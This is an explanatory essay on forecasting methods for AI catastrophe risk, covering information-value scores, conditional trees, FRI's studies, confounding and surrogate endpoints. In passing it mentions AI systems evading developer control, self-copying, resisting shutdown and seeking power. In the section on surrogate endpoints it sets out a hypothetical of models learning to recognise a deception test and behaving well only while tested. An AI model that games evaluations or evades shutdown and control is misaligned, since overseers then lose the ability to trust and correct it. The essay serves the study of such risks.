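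This is the improvement in logarithmic score that a forecaster who now believes q expects from reporting q instead of p. The first term covers the futures in which U happens, and the second covers the rest. The result is zero if the belief hasn't changed and positive otherwise. VOI averages it over the two possible answers to the indicator:

VOI = c × D(y, p) + (1 − c) × D(n, p)

Suppose U is whether an AI accident will cause $100 billion of damage by 2040, and a forecaster gives it a 10% chance. The indicator is whether a smaller accident will cause $1 billion of damage by 2030. She gives that a 20% chance, and would raise her estimate for U to 25% if it happened. Her estimate if it doesn't happen must then be 6.25%, because 20% × 25% + 80% × 6.25% = 10%. Using base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0.133 bits after a "yes" and 0.013 bits after a "no". VOI is therefore 0.2 × 0.133 + 0.8 ×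 0.013, or 0.037 bits.

VOI also equals the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero for someone who is certain and reaches its maximum, 1 bit, at 50%. The forecaster's entropy is 0.469 bits now. It would be 0.811 bits after a "yes" and 0.337 bits after a "no", for an average of 0.432 bits when weighted by the probability of each answer. The expected fall is 0.037 bits, the same as before.

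In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues wrongly equate the divergence after a "yes" with the fall in entropy. In this example, a "yes" makes the forecaster less certain, because it moves her from 10% to 25%, which is closer to 50%. Her entropy rises by 0.342 bits, while the divergence is 0.133 bits. When a belief moves from p to q, the divergence exceeds the fall in entropy by (q − p) log((1 − p)/p). This excess is proportional to q − p, so it averages to zero over the two answers. The error doesn't affect the scores, which use the average.

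The most informative indicator possible would be the answer to U itself, which would remove all the uncertainty. The maximum VOI is therefore H(p), and dividing by it gives the percent of maximum:

POM VOI = VOI / H(p)

For the $1 billion accident, this is 0.037/0.469, or 7.9%. Raw VOI depends on the base of the logarithm (the same question scores 0.011 in base 10, which FRI uses), but the base cancels out in POM VOI.

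### Comparing three indicators

The same forecaster could consider two other indicators for the $100 billion accident.

| Indicator, by 2030 | Chance of "yes" | U after "yes" | U after "no" | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) An AI accident causes $1 billion of damage | 20% | 25% | 6.25% | 7.9% |
| (b) A different company leads a chatbot leaderboard | 50% | 11% | 9% | 0.17% |
| (c) An AI system evades its developer's control for a month | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 5.5% |

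The leaderboard question is the most uncertain of the three but the least informative, because neither answer would move the forecaster by more than one percentage point. A tournament organizer who wants questions that divide forecasters might well choose it first.

The question about evading control scores 32 times as high as the leaderboard question, even though the forecaster is almost sure the answer will be "no". About 98% of its score comes from the small chance of a "yes". McCaslin and colleagues' 10% minimum for warning signs would have excluded it. Their rule has some merit, because the score of a rare indicator depends heavily on a probability that people find hard to judge. If she had said 0.1% instead of 1%, the question would have scored only about 0.5%.

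Dividing by entropy matters most for people who think U is very unlikely. Someone who puts U at 0.1% has an entropy of 0.011 bits, so no question could give them even a third of the raw VOI that (a) has for the forecaster at 10%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) chose a logarithmic measure in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Squared distance would count the second move 900 times as heavily as the first. KL divergence reduces this to about nine times, and the first move counts for more only after dividing by each person's entropy.

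Even good questions tend to have a low POM VOI. For someone who puts the probability of U at 25%, an indicator would need a 20% chance of lowering that to about 6%, and an 80% chance of raising it to about 30%, to reach a POM VOI of roughly 5%.

### Checking that the forecasts are coherent

The two conditional forecasts must average back to the current one, weighted by the chance of each answer:

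p = c × y + (1 − c) × n

FRI asked for p, c and y in its surveys and calculated n from them. Suppose someone gives U a 10% chance overall and a 50% chance if C happens, and gives C a 40% chance. These answers imply a 20% chance that both happen, which is more than the 10% chance they gave U overall. Solving for n gives about −17%, which is impossible, so at least one of the three answers has to change.

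Rosenberg and colleagues asked people to revise answers like these. The team then dropped six of the 647 sets because they were still incoherent, and seven more because they implied a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. But passing the check isn't strong evidence of careful thought. If U has a 10% chance and C has a 5% chance, for example, any value of y will pass.

The same rule limits how much people can expect to change their minds. A forecaster who puts U at 0.1% can't put more than a 10% chance on learning something that would raise it to 1%. One skeptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. That meant their current forecast was too low, and they were inclined to multiply it by ten.

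*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* treats incoherent answers differently. In its example, an expert first puts U at 10%, then thinks about a related event and gives conditional forecasts that average 13%. The post's formula keeps the original 10% and counts the inconsistency as information, because thinking about the event changed the expert's mind.

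This is reasonable for someone exploring their own views, but it can give a high score to an irrelevant question. If the expert now puts U at 13% whether or not the event happens, learning the answer would not change that forecast. Yet measuring both conditionals against the old 10% gives a POM VOI of 1.4%, about eight times the score of the leaderboard question. Anyone comparing questions should ask for a revised forecast of U and calculate the score from that.

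### Measuring whether an answer would narrow a disagreement

Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how far two people expect an answer to bring their beliefs about U closer together. FRI measures their disagreement by adding the divergence in both directions. If their probabilities are a and b:

G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

VOD is the disagreement now minus the expected disagreement once C resolves:

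VOD = G now − (r × G after "yes" + (1 − r) × G after "no")

Here r is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C. FRI converts each probability to odds, takes the square root of their product, and converts the result back to a probability.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob, who disagree about whether AI will end in catastrophe:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
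| Chance of AGI | 99% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 60% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 60% | 0.4% |

In base 10, their disagreement is 1.28. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.53 if it didn't. Their odds on AGI are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, so their compromise probability is 50% and the expected disagreement is about 0.77. VOD is 0.52, or 40% of the original disagreement.

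Neither of them believes the 50%, though. Alice is almost certain that AGI will arrive and that Bob will then come round to her view. Bob expects it not to arrive, which would leave them slightly further apart. A positive VOD therefore doesn't mean that both people expect to agree more.

VOD can also be negative. Two participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study considered whether, in some year before 2071, the world economy would be at least 15% larger than in any earlier year. One gave this a 35% chance and put the risk of existential catastrophe at 60% with such growth and 14% without it. The other gave it a 52% chance and put the risk at 1% with such growth and 20% without it. Their current forecasts of catastrophe are therefore about 30% and 10%, but would become 60% and 1% if the growth occurred. By FRI's formula, their expected disagreement is nearly five times their current disagreement.

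The first of the two took such growth as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. The second pointed out that the criteria exclude anything produced by AI outside human control, so a "yes" would suggest that people had learned to control powerful systems. The question would be very informative to each of them, but it would not help settle their argument.

### Whose expectations the score measures

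VOI measures what forecasters expect to learn, which may differ from what they actually learn. If someone wrongly believes that chatbot rankings predict disasters, they will give a question about rankings a high score. Forecasters may also fail to update as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when their first questions resolve in 2030.

Scores also depend on who is asked, so a single score for Alice and Bob would hide the differences between them. The AGI question has a VOI of zero for Alice, who would stay at 60% whatever the answer, and a POM VOI of about 41% for Bob. Alice would also expect Bob to learn about 90 times as much as he expects to, because she is nearly sure of the answer that would surprise him.

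A forecast of U if C happens can reflect both what C would cause and what C would be a sign of, as prices in conditional markets can. Calculating VOI requires a forecast that includes both, because VOI depends on what someone would believe after learning that C had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people could have read their wording as asking only about the effect of C, but they think most participants gave forecasts that included both.

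In a small group, one person can determine the average. Eight superforecasters rated FRI's question about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life, and its mean POM VOI was 3.55%. One forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of AI-caused extinction from 0.1% to 10% if the event happened. That forecaster's score was 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. If that forecaster had said 1% instead of 10%, their score would have been 0.9% and the group's mean about 0.5%.

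McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean because an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction among forecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues reported medians instead, which one person can't distort as easily. But a median is zero whenever most of the group wouldn't update at all, even if the rest would change their minds completely. With eight or eleven people, researchers can easily publish every individual score next to the average, so readers can see whether a high score reflects wide agreement or one unusual forecast.

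### Information that could change a decision

In decision theory, value of information has a different meaning. EA Forum's *Value of information* defines it as how much additional information improves an agent's decision. It is the expected result of choosing the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of choosing the best action now. An answer that couldn't change the agent's action has no value in this sense, however much it changes the agent's beliefs.

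Suppose a government could buy a safeguard that would certainly prevent the $100 billion accident. If it cares only about expected cost, it should buy a $30 billion safeguard only if the chance of the accident is above 30%, so it shouldn't buy one at 10%. The table shows how much each of the three indicators would be worth if the answer arrived in time, first with a $30 billion safeguard and then with a $10.5 billion one.

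| Indicator | POM VOI | Value with a $30 billion safeguard | Value with a $10.5 billion safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) $1 billion accident | 7.9% | $0 | $2.9 billion |
| (b) Leaderboard | 0.17% | $0 | $0.25 billion |
| (c) Evading control | 5.5% | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion |

The accident question has the highest POM VOI but is worthless to a government considering the $30 billion safeguard, because even a "yes" would raise the risk only to 25%, too low to justify buying it. A "yes" to the question about evading control would raise the risk to 90%, and buying the safeguard would then save $60 billion on average. That answer has a 1% chance, so the question is worth $0.6 billion. With the cheaper safeguard, the accident question becomes the most valuable. Even the leaderboard question is worth something, because its answer could put the risk at 11%, just above the new threshold of 10.5%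 for buying the safeguard.

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, show that KL divergence can be the value of information in a decision problem, while the plain distance between an old belief and a new one cannot. For KL divergence, one such problem is reporting a probability and being paid by the logarithmic score. POM VOI is therefore the right measure for forecasters paid this way, but a government buying a safeguard has different payoffs.

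POM VOI also ignores when the answer arrives. If U is whether humanity will be extinct by 2100, the question of whether it will be extinct by 2099 would score close to 100%, but its answer would come too late to be useful. *The promise of conditional forecasting* recommends banning indicators whose criteria overlap with those of the ultimate question, which would remove this one. A late indicator with separate criteria could still get a high score.

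A question writer with a particular decision in mind can ask the decision-maker in advance what probability of U would change their action and by what date they would need to know it. An indicator that can't move the forecast past that threshold by that date has no value for that decision.

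## Generating questions with conditional trees

POM VOI can only rank questions that someone has already thought of. To get good questions from experts, the Forecasting Research Institute uses conditional trees, which are small diagrams of indicator events showing the probability of "yes" on the ultimate question given each event. In an example with invented figures from McCaslin and colleagues, learning that a person is vaccinated against a disease halves their chance of infection, and then learning that they have been exposed multiplies it by 3.5. In an AI tree, the outcome is extinction instead of infection, and the indicator events might be a serious accident or a failure of safety research.

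### The one-hour interview

The interviewer spends about ten minutes explaining the exercise, then asks for the expert's current probability for the ultimate question. The interviewer needs an overall probability to compare with the later answers, so an answer that rests on an assumption, such as "very likely if we do nothing", isn't enough.

Next they settle on dates. FRI began with 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these suited experts who expected powerful AI soon rather badly, so the interviewers started letting people choose their own. For each date, they spend about 15 minutes on four steps:

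1. The interviewer asks what could happen by that date that would most raise the expert's probability, counting only events with at least a 10% chance.
2. After some brainstorming, the interviewer reads the list back and the expert picks the best event, or combines several with AND or OR.
3. The expert estimates how likely the event is and how likely the ultimate outcome would be if it happened.
4. The interviewer adds the event and the new probability to the diagram, and they move on to the next date.

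For example, an expert might start with a probability of 10%, then say that a serious accident by 2030 would raise this to 15% and that a failure to respond by 2050 would then raise it to 30%. In FRI's interviews, the average event multiplied the expert's starting probability by 1.89.

The interviewer doesn't ask for detailed resolution criteria because few experts have experience writing them and the interview lasts only an hour. Question writers draft the criteria afterwards from the interviewer's notes, which causes the losses of meaning described earlier.

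McCaslin and colleagues report several problems with the interviews. They often ran out of time, and FRI's interviewers forgot to ask how likely each event was, a question they later added to the script. Experts tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events. Some, mostly older professors, wouldn't keep to the format, which left the writers with little they could use. FRI suggests that future projects write only one or two questions per interview and consider dropping the third date.

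The interview script can also introduce bias. FRI's interviewers usually asked experts for events that would raise the risk, and asked for reassuring events mainly when an expert's estimate was already high. A question set built this way will contain more signs of danger than signs of safety, so an organizer who wants a balanced set has to ask every expert for both kinds of event.

### What the study found

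Between May 2022 and October 2023, FRI interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 questions. It offered $1,000 to any interviewee whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. Eight superforecasters, who on average put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.25%, then rated 13 of the tree questions and ten popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold. All eight superforecasters rated two of the platform questions, and seven rated the remaining eight questions in a follow-up survey.

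The table shows the top and bottom of the resulting list, along with the best platform question.

| Question | Source | Mean POM VOI |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | Tree | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030 | Tree | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Tree | 1.68% |
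| Developers shut down a costly AI system that seeks power by 2050 | Tree | 1.59% |
| By 2030, experts think that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | Tree | 1.37% |
| OpenAI says by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Platform | 0.28% |
| AI systems buy goods and services on their own by 2030 | Tree | 0.02% |
| RoboCup, the robot soccer competition | Platform | 0.02% |
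| AI-made movies | Platform | 0.00% |
| Chess-playing language models | Platform | 0.00% |

Nine of the 13 tree questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions resolving by 2030, the tree questions scored nine times as high on average (p = .025). Among later questions, they scored eleven times as high, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Because FRI made two comparisons, a strict correction would lower the significance threshold from .05 to .025, which makes the first result borderline.

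One forecaster also accounts for much of the gap. As the previous section explained, the question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life scored 3.55% because of that one person. If it had scored 0.5%, the average among the other seven, the ratio for 2030 questions would fall from nine to about six. The top question in the table also depends on one strong opinion.

An organizer who wants questions that several forecasters find useful might therefore prefer two from lower in the list, the power-seeking question and the pathogen question. The power-seeking question did best when FRI repeatedly resampled the later questions' ratings to see which scores held up. The raters agreed most about the pathogen question, although none of them gave it more than 5.2%.

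### How FRI chose the questions it compared

FRI filtered the tree questions but not the platform questions. The same eight superforecasters first rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. Five of FRI's teammates and collaborators, standing in for experts worried about AI, also ranked them. FRI used these results to choose nine for the main survey, then added two at random from those that both groups had placed in the bottom half. It later restored two more that the filter had removed, including the one about a million deaths, which then ranked first.

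FRI chose the platform questions for their popularity, without first checking whether anyone found them informative, so the study compared mostly hand-picked tree questions with popular platform questions. In their abstract, McCaslin and colleagues attribute the ninefold advantage to "the average conditional trees-generated question", but the study did not measure the average of all 75.

The two questions chosen at random hint at what an unfiltered comparison might show. They scored 0.02% and 0.26%, an average of 0.14%, while the ten platform questions averaged 0.12%. Two questions from the bottom half can't represent the whole set, but they show that questions from expert interviews aren't always informative.

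FRI's partial answer to this objection is that the filter worked badly. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between forecasters' quick ratings and their later ones was just 0.03, so choosing questions by the quick ratings can't have raised the average much. But such a low correlation also suggests that the ratings themselves are unreliable. Every forecaster gave the question on deep learning revenue a score of zero in the quick round, and it then came second among the 2030 questions in the main survey. One forecaster's score for the pathogen question fell from 43% to 1.2%, though FRI had reworded that question in between. The same forecaster's score for the question about AI shutting people out rose from 1.8% to 25% without any change to the wording.

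Ratings of the later questions seem steadier, with a correlation of 0.99. This is probably mostly due to the million-deaths question, which one forecaster rated very highly both times. For four of the other five questions, the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.4.

A fairer test would choose questions from both sources at random, or with the same filter, and hide each question's source from the raters. It would also need more raters. The eight superforecasters had just spent weeks in the project described below, debating AI risk with people who were worried about it, so they weren't typical even of superforecasters.

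### Experts and superforecasters favored different questions

FRI also surveyed 11 experts concerned about AI, who put the chance of extinction at about 17% on average. They were short of time, so each rated only three or six questions, and each question got four to six ratings. No two questions had scores that differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference closest to significance, between scores of 14.71% and 0.25%, had a p-value of .638.

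The experts' ratings show a less clear advantage for the tree method. The experts rated only two platform questions. One, on whether an AI will pass a strict version of the Turing test by 2030, came last at 0.15%. The other, on whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040, scored 4.19%, higher than nine of the 11 tree questions they rated. This is weak evidence because there were so few ratings, but it suggests that a popular question can also be informative.

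McCaslin and colleagues single out four questions on which the two groups had nearly opposite opinions. The table gives each group's mean POM VOI and the question's rank among the 13 that both groups rated.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction-level pathogens feasible by 2030 | 1.37% (4th) | 0.18% (12th) |
| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 | 0.14% (12th) | 4.19% (3rd) |
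| AI systems buy goods on their own by 2030 | 0.02% (13th) | 0.98% (7th) |
| No aligned AGI by 2070 | 0.37% (7th) | 14.71% (1st) |

"Nearly opposite" describes the first two questions better than the others, which one group ranked near the middle. On the last question, the groups also disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. A "yes" raised the experts' estimates of extinction risk by half on average, but lowered the superforecasters' by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all.

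Both groups put three of the same questions in the top half: those about AI shutting people out of ordinary life, the shutdown of a power-seeking system, and heavy investment in AI combined with little attention to safety.

A set with only the superforecasters' top three questions would have left out the two that experts found most informative. Interviewing experts avoids the bias towards popular questions, but the choice of interviewees and raters can introduce another bias. Publishing each group's ranking separately at least lets readers see this effect.

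### Combining questions into a tree

Ratings of single questions aren't enough to build a tree, because the events may be related. For example, if pathogens become cheap to make, an AI system may also be more likely to kill a million people. FRI therefore chose four high-scoring questions and asked the superforecasters how likely each of the 16 combinations of "yes" and "no" answers was, and how likely extinction would be if that combination happened.

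The seven superforecasters who completed the exercise gave an average probability of extinction of 0.94%. This would rise to about 10% if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did. The group gave a 2.82% chance that experts would judge the pathogens feasible and AI would also kill a million people. In that case, the probability of extinction would rise to 6.21%, 6.6 times the starting figure.

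The pathogen event and the million deaths overlap, so multiplying the ratings of the two single questions would count some of the same evidence twice. On average, the superforecasters expected the pathogen event to multiply their estimate by 1.9 and the million deaths to multiply it by 23, which would make 44 together. Part of the difference between 44 and 6.6 also comes from how FRI averaged the answers, since one extreme forecaster has more influence on the 23.

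For the experts, FRI drew only a diagram of three separate questions. It calculated the probabilities by applying each question's average multiplier to the whole group's 17%, although different experts had answered different questions. The diagram looks like a conditional tree, but nobody gave the forecasts for combinations of events that a conditional tree needs.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

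In April and May 2023, FRI tried a different way of finding informative questions: an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their task was to find "cruxes", indicators that would change their minds about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

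The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this change had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk received from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

One of the best cruxes resolving by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, so such a finding would worry them. The concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without these abilities appearing. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant,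 learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

Other questions were informative to only one group. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, and the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects and progress on many of its capabilities were weak cruxes, though both are popular topics. Each group also found questions about whether its own peers would change their minds very informative. Such changes are reasonable evidence but a poor early warning, because peers change their minds only after noticing something else.

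The Forecasting Research Institute argues in its summary of the project that no single question is likely to settle a large disagreement, because people who expected one to settle it would already disagree less. The previous section's example of Alice and Bob is an exception. One question would remove 40% of their disagreement, because they agree about what AGI would mean and differ only on whether it will arrive. The low figure for the METR question suggests that the real groups differ about what the evidence would mean, or about what happens after 2030.

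Their longer-range forecasts support this. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. The two groups gave similar chances that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years (30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group). A question that resolves by 2030 can do little to settle whether something will happen this century or several centuries later.

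Several cruxes together might close more of the gap than one, but FRI didn't ask how the answers were related, so nobody can simply add up the effects. This project also doesn't provide independent support for the trees study, because the eight superforecasters who rated the tree questions had all taken part in the project, and FRI drew its 11 expert raters from the same list of candidates.

### Cheaper ways to find questions

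FRI's method is expensive, and experts were much more willing to be interviewed than to rate questions afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models or paid crowds could do some of the work.

A small test of the first idea, described in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025), had encouraging results. In a session at a 2023 forecasting conference, half of the participants wrote indicators for hard questions, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex couples in 2050. The other half rated the indicators by making forecasts, without knowing that a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task had written some of them. On average, the model's indicators scored higher. Molly, a co-author of FRI's study, stresses that this was a very small tournament. The human writers also had only a conference session to work in, whereas FRI's experts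 each had an hour with a trained interviewer. Since GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than today's models, the experiment is worth repeating on a larger scale.

The same post suggests having people forecast on each other's trees. Two experts may divide a subject differently, with one thinking about "institutional competence" in general and the other about how governments handle particular crises. Correcting someone else's tree is easier than building one from scratch, and each expert may find an event they had left out of their own tree.

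McCaslin and colleagues mention that FRI also ran a conditional trees experiment on baseball games, but they report no results from it. Baseball has an advantage over extinction as a test because games end within hours, so researchers can check whether the indicators that people rated highly improved their forecasts.

### Whether conditional forecasts can be trusted

Every score in both FRI studies depends on people saying what they would believe if something happened. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often struggled with this at first. The forecasters committed the conjunction fallacy, giving impossible combinations of answers like the one in the previous section, and FRI's survey software prompted them to revise their answers.

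Software can also keep the answers consistent from the start. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* explains that the company's AI forecasting tool forecasts an outcome with and without a condition in one joint step, to keep the two forecasts compatible. This should prevent contradictions, though two consistent forecasts can still both be wrong.

The accuracy of a conditional forecast is hard to check because it can be scored only if its condition comes true. The superforecasters gave the million-deaths event about a 6% chance, so by their own estimate there is about a 94% chance that nobody will ever be able to score their forecasts conditional on it. In the tree with 16 combinations, only one combination can happen, and even then the extinction question resolves in 2100. McCaslin and colleagues say there is little experimental evidence on how to ask for conditional forecasts,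 and that most studies of forecasting cover two years or less.

More forecasters would reduce the influence of one extreme answer. In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues posted the extinction question and four of their best indicators on Metaculus, along with four "conditional pairs". In each pair, forecasters estimate the probability of extinction if the indicator happens and if it doesn't. McCaslin and colleagues suspected that these complex questions would be less fun and attract fewer forecasters. But even a large crowd would have to wait until 2100 to learn whether its conditional forecasts were right.

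Researchers can check sooner, once the 2030 questions resolve, whether people change their minds when they said they would. There is already some reason to doubt that they will. Between July 2023 and the combinations survey in early 2024, one superforecaster's estimate of extinction rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and another's from 1% to 4.2%. A fourfold rise is more than the group, on average, had expected from a "yes" to 11 of the 13 tree questions. FRI thinks the changes may have come from events in those months or from working through the combinations. If they came from working through the combinations, the earlier forecasts had left out things the superforecasters already knew.

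### Signs and causes

FRI's interviewers accepted both signs and causes of extinction as indicators, and didn't ask which one an expert had in mind. Both are useful for choosing what to watch. But mistaking a sign for a cause can be disastrous when choosing a policy, because suppressing the sign may leave the risk unchanged.

Scott Alexander's election example in *Mantic Monday* shows how a conditional forecast can hide an event's causal effect when the event is also evidence of something else. The Republicans are in power. One conditional market forecasts economic growth if they win, and another forecasts growth if the Democrats win. There is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before the election.

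| | No oil (75%) | Oil (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth if Democrats win | 5% | 10% |
| Growth if Republicans win | 2% | 7% |
| Chance that Republicans win | 50% | 90% |

Democratic policies add three points of growth in both columns. But a Republican victory is also a sign of oil. The Republicans' overall chance of winning is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 90%, or 60%. Oil accounts for 22.5 points of that 60, so the chance of oil given a Republican victory is 37.5%. Given a Democratic victory, it is only 2.5 points out of 40, or 6.25%. Accurate traders would therefore set these prices:

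- Growth if Republicans win: 0.375 × 7% + 0.625 × 2% = 3.875%
- Growth if Democrats win: 0.0625 × 10% + 0.9375 × 5% = 5.3125%

The prices differ by 1.44 points, less than half of the true effect. Oil adds five points of growth and is 31.25 percentage points more likely after a Republican victory, so it raises the Republican price by 1.56 points relative to the Democratic price. If Democratic policies added only one point of growth, the Republican price would be 0.56 points higher, and a voter who trusted the markets would choose the worse party. Statisticians call this confounding. More traders or better forecasts wouldn't remove it, because the prices correctly estimate growth given each party's victory, which is different from the effect of that party's policies.

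Alexander proposes a second pair of markets, in which people bet today on what the first pair's prices will be on the day before the election. By then everyone will know whether there is oil, so the difference between the two prices will reflect only the parties' policies. The expected prices are 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 10% = 6.25% for the Democrats and 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 7% = 3.25% for the Republicans, which gives the correct difference of three points. He admits that this fails if something traders can't see affects both the vote and the economy. For instance, voters may notice their own finances improving before any statistics show it.

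The same problem could make a good AI law look dangerous. Suppose advanced AI has a 20% chance of proving hard to control, and politicians are much more likely to pass a strict law if it does.

| | Hard to control (20%) | Easy to control (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 20% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe without it | 40% | 2% |

The law halves the risk in both cases. Yet a perfectly accurate tree would show a 13.7% risk if the law passes and 4.0% if it doesn't, because AI is hard to control in two-thirds of the futures with the law. A minister who read the tree as advice would oppose a law that cuts the overall risk from 9.6% to 4.8%.

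Something similar may affect the Forecasting Research Institute's real questions. Its experts said their estimate of the risk of extinction would nearly double if AI systems shut people out of ordinary life. A reader of the institute's online summary found this surprising, since such a warning could also push governments to act. One of the study's authors replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that they might not have expected this kind of harm to provoke a useful response. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group lowered its estimate when asked to suppose that escalating incidents had killed many people or done great damage, mostly because it expected society to react. Readers can't tell from the two multipliers alone how much each group thought the events would reveal about AI and how much it expected people to do in response.

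McCaslin and colleagues choose policies in a separate stage, in which experts and forecasters predict how much each policy would reduce the risk and what it would cost. The questions at that stage have to be worded so that forecasters don't factor in the reasons a policy might be adopted. The COVID-19 forecasters described earlier assumed that each policy would start at once with everything else unchanged, and a question about an AI law could include the same assumption. In the example above, forecasters would then answer 4.8% with the law and 9.6% without it.

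## Choosing near-term indicators for distant outcomes

A medical trial that measures how long patients live can take many years, so researchers often have to measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumor size. They call this substitute a surrogate endpoint. A near-term indicator of AI risk serves the same purpose and can fail in the same ways.

### What makes a stand-in valid

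In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for surrogate endpoints. A test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome. For this, it isn't enough that the surrogate predicts the outcome. It must also capture the treatment's whole effect. If T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, the condition is:

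P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

In other words, once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, also knowing which treatment they had should not improve our prediction of their outcome. The condition fails if the treatment also affects the outcome in another way, such as through a side effect.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is an example of this failure. After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress extra beats, expecting to save lives. The trial's researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26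 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Heart-rhythm problems, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

Extra heartbeats predicted death in untreated patients. But the drugs reduced extra beats while more than doubling the death rate, so the number of extra beats did not indicate whether the treatment worked.

Something similar could happen with a test for deception in AI models. Suppose 40% of models fail the test, and 20% of those deceive users after release, compared with 2% of those that pass. Then 9.2% of all models deceive users. Developers then train their models until only 10% fail. If the deception rates among passing and failing models stay the same, the overall share should fall to 3.8%. But the training might also teach some models to recognize the test and behave well only while taking it. If that raises the deception rate among passing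 models to 9%, the overall share rises to 10.1%, even though fewer models fail the test.

A forecaster who only watches an indicator needs its relationship with the outcome to stay the same, but doesn't need the indicator to meet Prentice's criterion. Extra heartbeats, for example, would still help an insurer predict which untreated patients will die. An indicator's relationship with the outcome is less likely to stay the same once developers start training models to do well on the indicator.

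### Combining several short-term measures

One measure seldom captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They first use data on people whose long-term outcomes are already known to estimate how well the short-term measures, taken together, predict the long-term outcome Y:

index = E[Y | S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ]

They then calculate this index for everyone in a new experiment and estimate the treatment's long-term effect as the difference between the average index with the treatment and without it. In a test on a California job-training program, employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years.

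The method assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the short-term measures, and that these measures predict the outcome equally well in the old data and the new experiment. The second assumption is plausible for job training because people have been finding and losing jobs under similar conditions for decades.

There is no set of past cases in which AI did or didn't cause human extinction, so researchers can't use such data to choose indicators for it. The conditional forecasts in a conditional tree substitute for these data, but they come from people's judgment.

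Researchers could test indicators better against a less distant outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a survey that asked its LEAP panel whether an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. If several such events happen, researchers will be able to check which earlier indicators predicted them. They would still have to argue separately that disasters of this size are informative about extinction.

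### Judging forecasters by questions that have resolved

People sometimes also use resolved questions to decide whose views about the distant future to trust. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the best test of this so far. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and domain experts make forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

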